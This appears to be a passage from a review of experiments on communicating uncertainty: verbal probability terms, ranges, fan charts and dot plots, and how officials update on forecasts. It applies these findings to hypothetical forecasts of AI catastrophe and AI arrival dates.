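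| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | Chose an amount outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The first two phrases are the IPCC's own. People understood all four as similar probabilities, but "unlikely" made most of them think of an amount that the models did not project. A larger experiment with 481 people used a simpler chart, which showed how many of 200 model runs produced each amount. For "unlikely", 60% still chose an amount that no run had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Most participants could read the chart correctly, and they made this choice as often as those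 who couldn't. Other experiments found a similar preference for extreme values when "unlikely" came with a percentage, so adding a number may not remove this impression.

These results matter for tails because a forecaster may call an outcome "unlikely" even though several serious models predict it, and readers may then conclude that it is a fringe idea. The IPCC's label "low-likelihood, high-impact" could have a similar effect, since "the likelihood is low" performed worse than the positive phrases, though Juanchich and colleagues did not test the label itself.

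In a later experiment, 802 people each read one of four IPCC-style statements about global warming reaching 3°C. They estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the statement, said whether it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C or staying below that level, and rated their own concern from 1 to 4.

| Wording | Scientists who would agree, out of 100 | Said it drew attention to 3°C happening | Average concern |
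|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range did as well as "a small probability", and stating what was likely instead did no better than "unlikely". In another experiment, with 497 people, the "likely" version of two statements suggested more agreement and better evidence than the "unlikely" version. However, readers learn little about the tail from a sentence about the likely outcome. Juanchich and colleagues therefore recommend a positive phrase for the rare event itself.

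The wording made no significant difference to how concerned people felt. In the final experiment, "a small probability" scored higher on concern, but Juanchich and colleagues had asked how much concern the statement aimed to cause, not how much people felt. The best evidence on behaviour comes from an earlier computer game they cite, in which players were less willing to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability".

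The effect on perceived agreement also depends on what readers already believe. In the final experiment, with 873 people, the effect was clear for a statement that predicted less warming than most people expected, on a low-emissions path. It disappeared for a path closer to current trends, where the predicted temperature was higher. Perhaps people who expected more warming thought "unlikely" played down a danger and assumed other scientists would object.

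### The case for words

Scientists have good reasons for expressing probabilities in words. Patt and Schrag argue that experts often can't agree on a probability for an extreme event, and that requiring one might mean leaving the event out of an assessment. Many readers also find words more natural for events that happen only once. A 2% chance of catching malaria on a trip can mean that two travellers in a hundred catch it, but the chance of a one-metre rise in sea level can't be expressed as a share of a group. Ho and colleagues note that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, partly because an exact number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. All of these arguments apply to AI catastrophes, because they have no precedent and experts disagree enormously about them.

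But a range can also express disagreement, and it shows how large the disagreement is. Experts can choose a range, such as "between 1% and 10%", that is no more precise than their knowledge. Words often add vagueness that the writer never intended. Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the IPCC's authors meant a probability below 70% when they wrote "very likely", yet a quarter of readers understood it that way. They call this an "illusion of communication", because each person assumes that everyone else gives the word the same meaning.

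Numbers may also protect a forecaster's reputation. *When unlikely outcomes occur* studied what people think of a forecaster after an "unlikely" event has happened, and found that opinions changed least when the forecast had been numerical, whether a single figure or a range. An event with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, but people who heard only "unlikely" may think the forecaster was wrong. This matters for tail risks because a forecaster who warns of many of them should expect some to occur.

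Context can also affect how people understand numbers. Patt and Schrag cite an experiment in which people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta later remembered a higher percentage than those who thought it was Honolulu. Ho and colleagues add that a reader can take a number without a qualifier to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much.

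Budescu recommends that the IPCC print a numerical range beside every probability term, use ranges that don't overlap, and let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), by a researcher who has written with Budescu's team, reports that the IPCC amended its guidance partly in response to the 2009 paper. In 2016, however, Budescu was still asking for a range beside every term.

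### One AI forecast in three wordings

None of these experiments used a sentence about AI. They used climate, weather and medical examples, so we can only infer how their results apply to a forecast such as a 5% chance that AI systems will cause at least ten million deaths by 2050.

| Wording | Measured with other subjects | Inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|
| "It is very unlikely that AI will cause ten million deaths by 2050." | Only 16% of estimates for "very unlikely" were in the right range. "Unlikely" directed attention to the event not happening. | Officials would imagine very different probabilities, and some would take the sentence as a dismissal. |
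| "There is a small probability that AI will cause ten million deaths by 2050." | "A small probability" suggested more agreement among scientists, but people read it as 15% on average. | Officials would pay more attention to the possibility but might think it three times as likely as the forecaster does. |
| "There is a small probability, about 5%, that AI will cause ten million deaths by 2050." | Numbers brought more readings of the IPCC's terms into the right range. | More officials would think of a figure near 5%, though many could still misread it. |

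Juanchich and colleagues tested "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely", so the first row assumes that adding "very" does not weaken the effect. None of the studies tested the exact combination in the third row. It is still the best choice of the three, because the number corrects the main weakness of "a small probability" and the positive phrase keeps the reader's attention on the event.

The difference between the wordings could be large. At 5%, the expected number of deaths from this outcome alone is 500,000. An official who reads "very unlikely" as 33%, the median in the Illinois experiment, would get 3.3 million, and one who reads it as "it won't happen" would get zero.

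All three sentences include a number of deaths and a date, which the phrase "AI catastrophe" leaves out. Budescu and colleagues advise forecasters to define the event as exactly as they can, because readers otherwise disagree about what would count as well as how likely it is. They found that people interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a specific rise in sea level, though the two sentences also differed in other ways.

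Changing the phrase may help least with officials who doubt the risk. In the temperature test, wording stopped affecting perceived agreement when the forecast was for more warming than people expected. A minister who thinks AI catastrophes happen only in fiction is in a similar position, because even a 5% chance is more than they expect. "Unlikely" may do more harm among readers who already take the risk seriously, because they could read it as a sign that the forecaster does not.

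## Experiments on ranges and charts

A probability, in words or numbers, suits an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a disaster. An arrival date or a death toll has many possible values, so forecasters usually give a range or a chart. Most experiments on how people read these have used symmetric ranges and curves, but forecasts of advanced AI are rarely symmetric.

### What readers imagine between two endpoints

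The hypothetical AI forecast with a median of 8 years and a σ of 1 has an 80% interval of 2 to 29 years, but readers who see only that range have to guess which years inside it are likelier. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which people's guesses differed a great deal. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most participants who saw only a range imagined either a flat distribution, in which every value is equally likely, or a bell curve. Some imagined a U shape, with the ends likelier than the middle.

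None of these shapes fits the AI forecast. The table shows how wrong a reader would be even if they understood that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the range and a 10% chance of falling above it.

| Shape | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's own curve | 8 years | 32% | 50% |
| Flat between the endpoints | 15.5 years | 18% | 27% |
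| Bell curve | 15.5 years | 16% | 23% |

The reader nearly doubles the median wait and halves the chance of arrival within five years, without misreading anything the forecaster wrote.

In Dieckmann's studies, people shown a range were more likely to imagine a bell curve if they also saw a best estimate or a picture of a bell curve. That helps when the quantity follows a bell curve. But because the picture was symmetric, the studies don't show whether readers would learn a lopsided shape as easily. Skill with numbers may not help much. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate people made more accurate estimates overall but were more likely than others to assume a nearly flat distribution.

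People also interpret ambiguous ranges in ways that suit them. In two later studies by Dieckmann's team, reported in *Seeing what you want to see*, participants' motives and worldviews affected the distribution they imagined within a range, even after the researchers controlled for numeracy and reasoning ability. This is the closest experimental support for Ord's worry that ministers who hear a wide range will pick the date they like. The bias was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. For the AI forecast, that could mean saying that there is about a one-in-four chance of arrival in each of four periods: the first 4 years, years 4 to 8, years 8 to 16, and after year 16.

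### Wide ranges look less certain

A wide range is more likely to contain the true value than a narrower range inside it, but many people see the narrower one as more certain. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues tested this in six experiments, reported in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*. In the first five, 923 students and online workers in Britain, Norway and the United States compared forecasts from two imaginary teams of climate scientists. For example, one team might predict 1.1°C to 6.4°C of warming and the other 2.2°C to 5.4°C.

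Across the four experiments that let people rate the two forecasts as equal or choose a middle option, 45% of participants linked certainty with the narrow range and 26% with the wide one. The question's wording mattered. Most people who had to choose the forecast that "conveys more uncertainty" correctly picked the wide range. When asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide range, and about a quarter chose the narrow one, which is logically impossible. In one experiment without the "equal" option, most people answered this question correctly, so some of the confusion may come from people who saw no real difference.

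Participants also thought the team with the narrow range had more expertise. A forecaster who gives a 25-year range for advanced AI may therefore seem to know less than one who gives a three-year range, even if the evidence supports the wider range.

Stating the probability seems to help. Løhre and colleagues cite a later study in which most people judged a wide range with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with 50%. They also suggest giving a narrow and a wide range together, although this makes the message more complicated. The AI forecast would then give a 50% chance of arrival in 4 to 16 years and an 80% chance in 2 to 29 years. The two ranges would also show the skew, as the IPCC's nested ranges for climate sensitivity do. Løhre's experiments can't show whether readers would notice the skew, because the two teams' ranges had almost the same midpoint.

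### Whether a range costs trust

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found little sign that admitting uncertainty makes people trust scientists and journalists less, as long as the uncertainty was given in numbers. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people. Some scientists and journalists leave out ranges because they expect to lose trust by including them.

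In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 without uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The drop with the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers was 4.6 with or without the range, and 4.2 with the sentence.

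Pooling the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range lowered trust in the number slightly, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of an article about the job market saw the unemployment rate alone, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the rate seem a little less certain but did not significantly affect trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

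The third experiment is the most useful for AI forecasts because one of its ranges was very wide. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, a ratio similar to that of the AI forecast's 2 to 29 years. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when the range appeared beside the central figure, but it fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale when the range appeared alone. A forecaster who gives only a range, perhaps to stop readers from fixing on one date, may therefore lose some trust.

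Differences in the participants' tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with Løhre's. Løhre's participants compared a wide range with a narrow one, while van der Bles's each saw a single range. Halving or doubling that range's width hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may not know whether a range is wide without something to compare it with. An honest AI forecast may therefore lose credibility mainly when it appears beside a falsely precise one, as often happens in briefings that collect several forecasts.

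The ranges in van der Bles's experiments were all symmetric or nearly symmetric around the estimate, and they described existing facts, not the future. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of this research, gives some evidence on forecasts. In studies of weather and climate, people trusted ranges more than single predictions, perhaps because they expect those subjects to be hard to predict.

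### The pull of the extreme value

The review of research on communicating uncertainty describes an early experiment that used a lopsided range. The psychologists Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic told Americans that a chemical in drinking water most likely gave people a one-in-a-million chance of cancer, but that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half of the participants thought the highest number was the correct one, though the sample was not representative. Similarly, some officials who hear that the risk of an AI catastrophe is "about 1%, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 10%" may remember 10%.

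Verbs such as "can" and "could" also draw attention to the extremes. In *It can become 5 °C warmer*, Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018) showed people graphs and statements about future warming, sea level and similar subjects in five experiments. Participants used "can" for the highest values in a distribution, however improbable, yet thought an outcome that "can" happen had a substantial chance of happening. A scientist may therefore write "it can become 5°C warmer" about the top of a range, and readers may think 5°C is fairly likely.

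Teigen gives the example of 100 batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People say that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours, even if as few as 5 of the 100 do, and that it "will" last 1.5. Headlines such as Defense One's "may arrive as soon as next year" use a similar verb for the earliest date in a forecast. The experiments concerned the largest amounts, not the earliest dates, so applying them to AI timelines is an inference. If the inference holds, readers of such headlines would think early arrival more likely than the forecaster does.

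Exceedance probabilities may cause the opposite error. Teigen argues that someone who hears "at least 1.5 degrees" will expect a value fairly close to 1.5, because a speaker expecting a much larger value would have chosen a higher threshold. The hypothetical forecast of deaths from AI gives a 1% chance of at least ten million deaths, but the average toll in those cases is 109 million, because one in ten of them kills a billion people. An official who pictures roughly ten million deaths would miss most of the expected loss, so a forecaster should give several thresholds, not only the lowest.

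Ranges also create a false boundary. People in the studies that Teigen reviews judged a forecast correct if the outcome fell anywhere in the range, even on its edge, and wrong if it fell just outside, whatever probability the forecaster gave the range. If advanced AI arrived after 30 years, many people would think the forecast of 2 to 29 years was wrong, even though it left a 10% chance of a later date.

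### Mistaking the peak for the average

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, compared density curves, the usual peaked drawings of a distribution, with eight other displays. These included an error bar, a pie chart, a box plot and a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the quantity is below each value. The participants were well educated but mostly had little technical training.

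The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people asked to find the mean on a density curve tended to choose the mode unless the chart marked the mean. An experiment can reveal this mistake only if the curve is skewed, because the mean and mode of a symmetric bell curve are the same. Someone who made this mistake with the AI forecast would read the average wait as 2.9 years instead of 13.2.

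The cumulative curve had the opposite strengths. Some people badly misjudged the mean when using it, but people generally used it very accurately to find the chance that the quantity would exceed a given value or fall between two values. Officials often need these probabilities, for example to judge whether AI will reach a milestone before a new law takes effect. From the cumulative curve for the AI forecast, a minister whose law will take five years to come into force could read off a 32% chance that the milestone will come sooner.

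Ibrekk and Morgan recommended drawing the cumulative curve directly above the density curve, on the same horizontal scale, and marking the mean on both. People who had partly forgotten their training in statistics did not give better answers because of it, and engineers made much the same errors as others. Officials with some technical background may therefore need the mean marked too.

People also struggle with skewed quantities when there is no chart. Participants in *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* estimated how many partners other people hoped to have over the next thirty years. Men hoped for 73.8 on average and women for 3.23, but the most common answer for both was one. Participants were very poor at guessing this most common answer, and did better when they estimated the whole distribution. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* similarly found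 that people who drew an entire distribution were more accurate than people who stated its key statistics. Participants in both studies made estimates instead of reading a forecast, but the results suggest that people can grasp a whole distribution better than the usual summary figures.

### Dots that readers can count

A quantile dot plot shows a distribution as stacked dots that each represent the same probability. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, and readers can find a probability by counting dots instead of estimating an area under a curve. The AI forecast would have 6 dots in the first five years, 10 in the first eight, and 2 beyond year 29, the last at about year 57. This makes the long tail easy to see.

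*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) reviews several tests in which people who saw these plots remembered distributions better and estimated probabilities more consistently than people who saw density curves. In another test, people who saw the plots made better decisions than people who saw ranges, density curves or verbal descriptions. *Imagining Replications* (Hullman, Kay and colleagues, 2017) found that displays made of discrete items helped people recall and estimate uncertainty in the results of scientific experiments. One likely reason is that people find counts easier than percentages. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes a course for gynaecologists in which 79% at first gave the wrong answer to a question about a patient's chance of breast cancer. After they learned to turn the percentages into counts of women, 87% answered correctly.

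Padilla's own two experiments also tested whether people can combine a distribution with a statement about how reliable it is, as the IPCC often asks its readers to do. Participants saw a quantile dot plot of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to spend money on aid for alpaca farmers in Peru, whose animals can die in the cold. Some also saw how confident the forecaster was. People chose more cautiously when the forecaster was less confident or the dots were more spread out. Padilla and colleagues therefore recommend giving a confidence rating beside the distribution. The American intelligence directive keeps confidence and likelihood apart, but this study suggests that readers can use both if one is shown as a chart. But the temperature forecasts were symmetric bell curves, so the experiments did not test how people weigh a long tail.

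Dot plots work less well for rare disasters. A plot of 100 dots for the hypothetical deaths from AI would have 90 dots at zero, nine at 10,000 and one at ten million. The billion-death disaster, which makes up most of the average, would have no dot because its chance is only one in a thousand. A plot of 1,000 dots would show it once, and readers could easily overlook that dot. A short table of exceedance probabilities would probably be clearer for this forecast, though these studies did not compare such tables with dot plots.

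### The Bank of England's comparison

After Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop its fan charts, economists there and elsewhere tested whether the charts work. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh*, showed invented inflation forecasts in six formats to 300 people representative of the British public and 75 experts, including economics students, financial journalists and central bank staff. The researchers asked how easy each format was to understand and how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range.

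| Format | Ease for the public, from 1 to 7 | Public who gave the right probability | Experts who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.2 | not shown in the chart | not shown in the chart |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 50% | 80% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | not shown in the chart | not shown in the chart |
| Range | 4.0 | 17% | 6% |
| Box plot | 3.9 | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 42% | 65% |

About 80% of the public and over 95% of the experts could find the most likely value in any format, but the formats differed in how well people understood everything else. Half of the public thought that the single line showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. The plain range scored badly partly because the researchers did not count one popular answer as correct, though they regarded it as understandable.

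Unlike a quantile dot plot, the dot plot in this test used one dot for each forecaster's most likely value, as in the charts that the US Federal Reserve publishes. The dots showed how far the forecasters disagreed but not how unsure each of them was. More than three-quarters of the public participants still worked out a specific probability from the single line or the dots. A briefing that plots one date for each of several AI experts invites the same mistake. If five experts each give a median between 2030 and 2034, the dots will look close together even if each expert's 80% interval spans 50 years.

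McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart is the best format overall. The public's combined accuracy scores were slightly higher with the speedometer, which marks ranges of outcomes and their probabilities around a dial, but both groups liked it least. The invented forecasts used symmetric random shocks, so the fan's central line was the mode, median and mean. These would differ on a skewed fan chart, so the experiment does not show whether readers would notice that inflation was likelier to end up above the line than below it. Journalists ignored this information in the Bank's real charts.

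### After the forecast misses

McMahon and colleagues then tested how people react when a forecast turns out wrong. They recruited 1,600 people in Britain to make forecasts for imaginary economies and paid them more for accurate ones. Participants saw 12 years of past inflation and central bank forecasts and predicted the next three years. They then saw the bank's new forecast, either as a single line or as a fan that covered 70% or 90% of possible outcomes. Next, they learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the forecast by a random amount, and then saw the bank's updated forecast. They could revise their predictions at every stage.

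Central banks want the public's expectations to stay anchored, meaning close to the bank's own forecasts. At the start, 65% of participants' predictions for the final year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast. This share rose to 90% when they saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after that forecast missed, and recovered to 84% after the update.

At first, predictions were on average 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast when people saw a fan chart than when they saw a single line. The fan chart helped after misses that moved inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast. In those cases, people who had seen it stayed closer to the bank's forecast than those who had seen a line, by 0.05 points on average, 0.12 if the miss was large, and 0.25 if it was large and upward. McMahon and colleagues compare this trade-off to an insurance policy.

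The fan chart gave only limited protection. Averaged over all the misses, it made no significant difference, and once people had seen the updated forecast, the two groups were about equally close to it. The narrow and wide fans gave similar protection, which suggests that people mainly needed a warning that the forecast could be wrong.

The fan's width did affect people's own sense of uncertainty. Participants had to choose upper and lower limits that would almost certainly include the true value. Between 65% and 75% of them chose a range narrower than the one that held the middle half of past inflation rates. Seeing the 90% fan widened their ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle-half range, while the 70% fan had no clear effect at first. Even with the 90% fan, the average range was too narrow. This may be partly because participants were paid more for narrower ranges, as long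 as the true value fell inside.

The inflation shocks in this experiment could go either way, and McMahon and colleagues leave asymmetric risks to future research. A forecaster who publishes the most likely date for an AI milestone faces a much more one-sided risk, because on the hypothetical curve the milestone would come later than that date about five times in six. If readers react to missed dates as they did to missed inflation forecasts, showing the whole curve from the start could protect the forecaster's credibility more often than it protected the bank's, but nobody has tested this with a skewed forecast.

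## Experiments with officials

Most of the evidence on words, ranges and charts comes from students and members of the public. Officials may respond differently, because they often already have views on the subject, may have a national position to defend, and get many of their forecasts from people who want something from them. Researchers have run experiments with climate negotiators, aid officials, civil servants and military officers. These experiments dealt with global warming, school enrolment and hostage rescues, not AI, so the results apply to AI forecasts only by inference.

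### Negotiators at the Paris conference

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, interviewed 217 people at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. They call all of them policymakers and say that more than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations, but their table of participants lists 104 negotiators, slightly under half. The questionnaire's other options for role included researcher, journalist and charity representative, so some of the non-negotiators may have had no part in government decisions.

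Participants gave a probability for each of four bands of warming by 2100, assuming that countries would keep the climate promises they had made for the conference. They thought 2–3°C was most likely, closely followed by 3–4°C. The median probability for less than 2°C was only 8%, although the conference later agreed to keep warming well below that level. Representatives of emerging economies gave warming above 4°C a probability about 10 percentage points higher than those of rich countries did. Only 18% of participants gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so Bosetti's team rescaled the rest.

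Participants then saw a chart of the warming that 30 climate models projected for one possible emissions path, in which emissions stayed roughly constant throughout the century. Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The plainest had a box covering the middle 90% of the models' projections, with a line at the mean. Another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the most detailed showed a dot for every model. Everyone then gave probabilities for the four bands again, this time assuming emissions followed that path.

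About 19% of participants adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% repeated their original answers in all four bands. The average gap between participants' answers and the forecast shrank by only about a fifth, and their new answers were closer to their original ones than to the forecast.

Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons why participants didn't move further toward the forecast. Participants were fairly confident in their first answers, and negotiators, who stayed further from the forecast than the others, may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some people may also have ignored the instruction to take the emissions path as given and allowed for other paths. If so, part of their apparent stubbornness was reasonable, because they were answering a different question.

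The most detailed chart, which showed every model, worked best. In the main analysis, people who saw it were about 16 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecast in any given band than those who saw the plain box. The gain was 12 to 19 points in other versions of the analysis. Showing only the models outside the box made no difference. But the advantage of the detailed chart was no longer statistically significant when Bosetti and colleagues used other measures, such as the total distance from the forecast across all four bands. This is promising but not strong evidence for showing officials the individual forecasts behind a range.

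### The band above 4°C

The detailed chart did better than the other formats in every band except the highest, warming above 4°C. That band is the tail of the forecast and covers the most damaging outcomes.

One possible reason is that 30 dots are too few to show a tail. Each dot represents about 3% of the models, so only one or two lie above the 95th percentile. Officials could see where most models clustered but learned little about how the probability fell beyond that. A chart of the dates given by individual AI forecasters would have the same weakness, and few surveys of leading forecasters include as many as 30.

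The measure of success is also least reliable in the tail. Bosetti and colleagues treated the spread of the models as the right answer, at least for anyone without private information about the climate. Yet the IPCC put less trust in the spread of its own models when it projected sea-level rise in 2013. An official who put more probability above 4°C than the models implied may have been similarly cautious or may have misread the chart, and the results cannot show which.

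### Good news and wide intervals

The Paris participants saw a single forecast. Officials more often receive a series of results, some encouraging and some not, with different margins of error. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how 400 people from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices handled such results. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers and aid agency staff.

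Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a cash-transfer or school-meals programme on enrolment. They then saw invented study results that were better or worse than they had expected, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, and assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville calculated how much weight each person gave to the new results, from 0 for ignoring them to 1 for adopting them completely.

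People gave more weight to good news than to bad news. The difference was about 0.17 on this scale when the analysis allowed for some careless answers, but smaller and not statistically significant when it included only answers between 0 and 1. There was weaker evidence that people paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, as only one of three versions of the test found it. The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they started with higher hopes for the programmes and were surer of them, despite knowing less about the research.

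These errors can build up. In a simulation with six new studies, a typical participant ended up estimating that a programme raised enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an ideal reasoner would have estimated 4.1. The participant's 95% interval was also 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. An official who reads one AI forecast after another could become overconfident in the same way, even if each forecast states its uncertainty accurately.

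The experiment used programmes that nearly everyone wanted to succeed. It is harder to predict which way a preference for good news would affect an official who reads about AI. A later arrival date for advanced AI is good news for a minister worried about losing control of AI systems, but bad news for one counting on AI to raise economic growth.

Participants did respond to wide intervals when they allocated money. In another part of the study, 308 people divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. When the results for cash transfers had wide intervals, people gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more.

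Participants also gave new information more weight when they saw more detail about the distribution. In a practice question about temperature, showing the range that held the middle half of the outcomes as well as the confidence interval raised that weight by about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. Vivalt and Coville point out that a bigger response is not always better, but the result gives some support to the advice to show two nested ranges.

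Another of their findings comes from a game with 877 online workers, not from officials. The workers bid more for a study described by its 99% confidence interval than for the same study described by its 95% interval, though the two descriptions gave the same information. They responded more sensibly to sample sizes, but an AI timeline has no sample size to report.

### Numbers before a risky decision

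Intelligence agencies have often avoided numerical probabilities, partly because they feared that decision-makers would treat the numbers as more scientific than they are and act too boldly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them American lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents.

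In one scenario, ISIS held three American aid workers in Syria. Half of the officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a particular compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The other half read that the chances were 65% and 80%. Officials rated their support for a rescue and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

Officials who read numbers were no more willing to act than those who read words. In a group of 199 who saw only the hostage rescue scenario, average support for the rescue fell from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Another group of 208 read several scenarios, including a drone strike and aid to local forces. Numbers lowered their support for the hostage rescue by a similar amount, but Friedman and colleagues found no significant change when they combined all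 the scenarios. These results don't support the fear that numbers encourage recklessness, and the evidence that numbers encourage caution comes mostly from the hostage rescue scenario.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers reduced support. One explanation is that officials can multiply numbers. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are give a 52% chance of success, and the officials had read that ISIS would almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid failed. Described as "likely" and "very likely", the same two chances sound much better than 52%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often depend on a similar chain of conditions, such as AI reaching a certain ability, escaping control and then causing mass deaths, so officials who read only words would find it hard to combine the probabilities.

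The extra caution may be less welcome in AI policy. In the hostage scenario, and in the choice between aid programmes and further research, stating the uncertainty more clearly made people more inclined to wait. If late rules for AI do far more harm than early ones, waiting is the riskier choice. A briefing that states the uncertainty should therefore also describe the harm that delay could do, or officials may take a wide range of dates as a reason to commission more research.

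### How sure officials are

Officials also estimate probabilities themselves. Friedman and colleagues asked the group of 208 to judge the chances that 35 statements about foreign affairs were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were about 14% less accurate than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The gap was 6–11% under other ways of scoring the phrases. Without the least accurate quarter of officials, the gap fell from 14% to 5%, and among the more accurate half it was not significant.

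*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) extended this work to 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, who made about 63,000 judgements. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Officials who answered in words were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time.

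Many of the statements in these surveys were true, so it was fairly easy to be wrong in calling one a "remote chance". Catastrophes are rare, so the figure for "remote chance" does not show that officials underestimate the risk of disasters by the same margin. The more useful result is that when officials said a statement had a 0% or 100% chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A minister who rules out a catastrophe or the early arrival of advanced AI may have just as little evidence for that certainty.

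Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some people for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, another armed group, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110%. The Paris participants had a related difficulty with their four bands of warming. Officials may therefore give a higher chance of advanced AI arriving before 2030 if they are asked only about that period than if they are asked to divide 100% among before 2030, the 2030s and later.

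A short warning about overconfidence improved officials' scores. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read about the overconfidence of earlier groups, which took them two minutes on average. On a scale where lower scores are better, the warned officials averaged 0.274 and the others 0.291. The gain was real but small, and the warned officials still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.250. Friedman tested each person only once, so he could not tell whether the effect lasted. He also measured how well officials form their own judgements, not how well they read someone else's forecast.

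### Advisers who want to persuade

These officials all received evidence meant to be neutral, but ministers often hear about AI from companies, campaigners and researchers who want a particular decision. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, studied how such people choose between words and numbers. They recruited 145 social scientists to describe the results of real policy studies to 66 policymakers, mostly civil servants in central government, in five countries.

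Each researcher saw how much a policy had changed an outcome, such as the share of people who applied to college. The researcher wrote a number for the policymaker, chose a phrase such as "modest" or "substantial" from a list, and then decided which of the two to send. Some earned a bonus if the policymaker's estimate was accurate. Others imagined that they wanted a grant or the policymaker's attention, and their chance of earning the bonus rose with the policymaker's estimate.

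Researchers who wanted to be accurate used words instead of numbers 13% of the time, while those with a reason to persuade did so 41% of the time, a difference of 29 percentage points after adjustment. The persuaders were also more likely to use words when the true effect was small. Compared with the other group, they exaggerated their numbers by 13%, but their words, such as "considerable" for a small effect, implied effects 49% larger.

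Researchers who had a reason to persuade policymakers raised their estimates by 22%. Words seemed to mislead the policymakers more than numbers did, but this comparison was inconclusive because it included only 57 estimates. The policymakers knew that some researchers had a reason to persuade them, but not which ones. They had also volunteered to help with research, so they were probably more used to reading evidence than most of their colleagues.

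The rest of the evidence comes from an online experiment with 1,000 members of the public, in which one person told another the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Senders with a reason to persuade were 25 percentage points more likely to use words rather than numbers. Receivers who knew about the sender's incentive hardly corrected for it, which suggests a declaration of interests at the top of a briefing may not protect the reader much.

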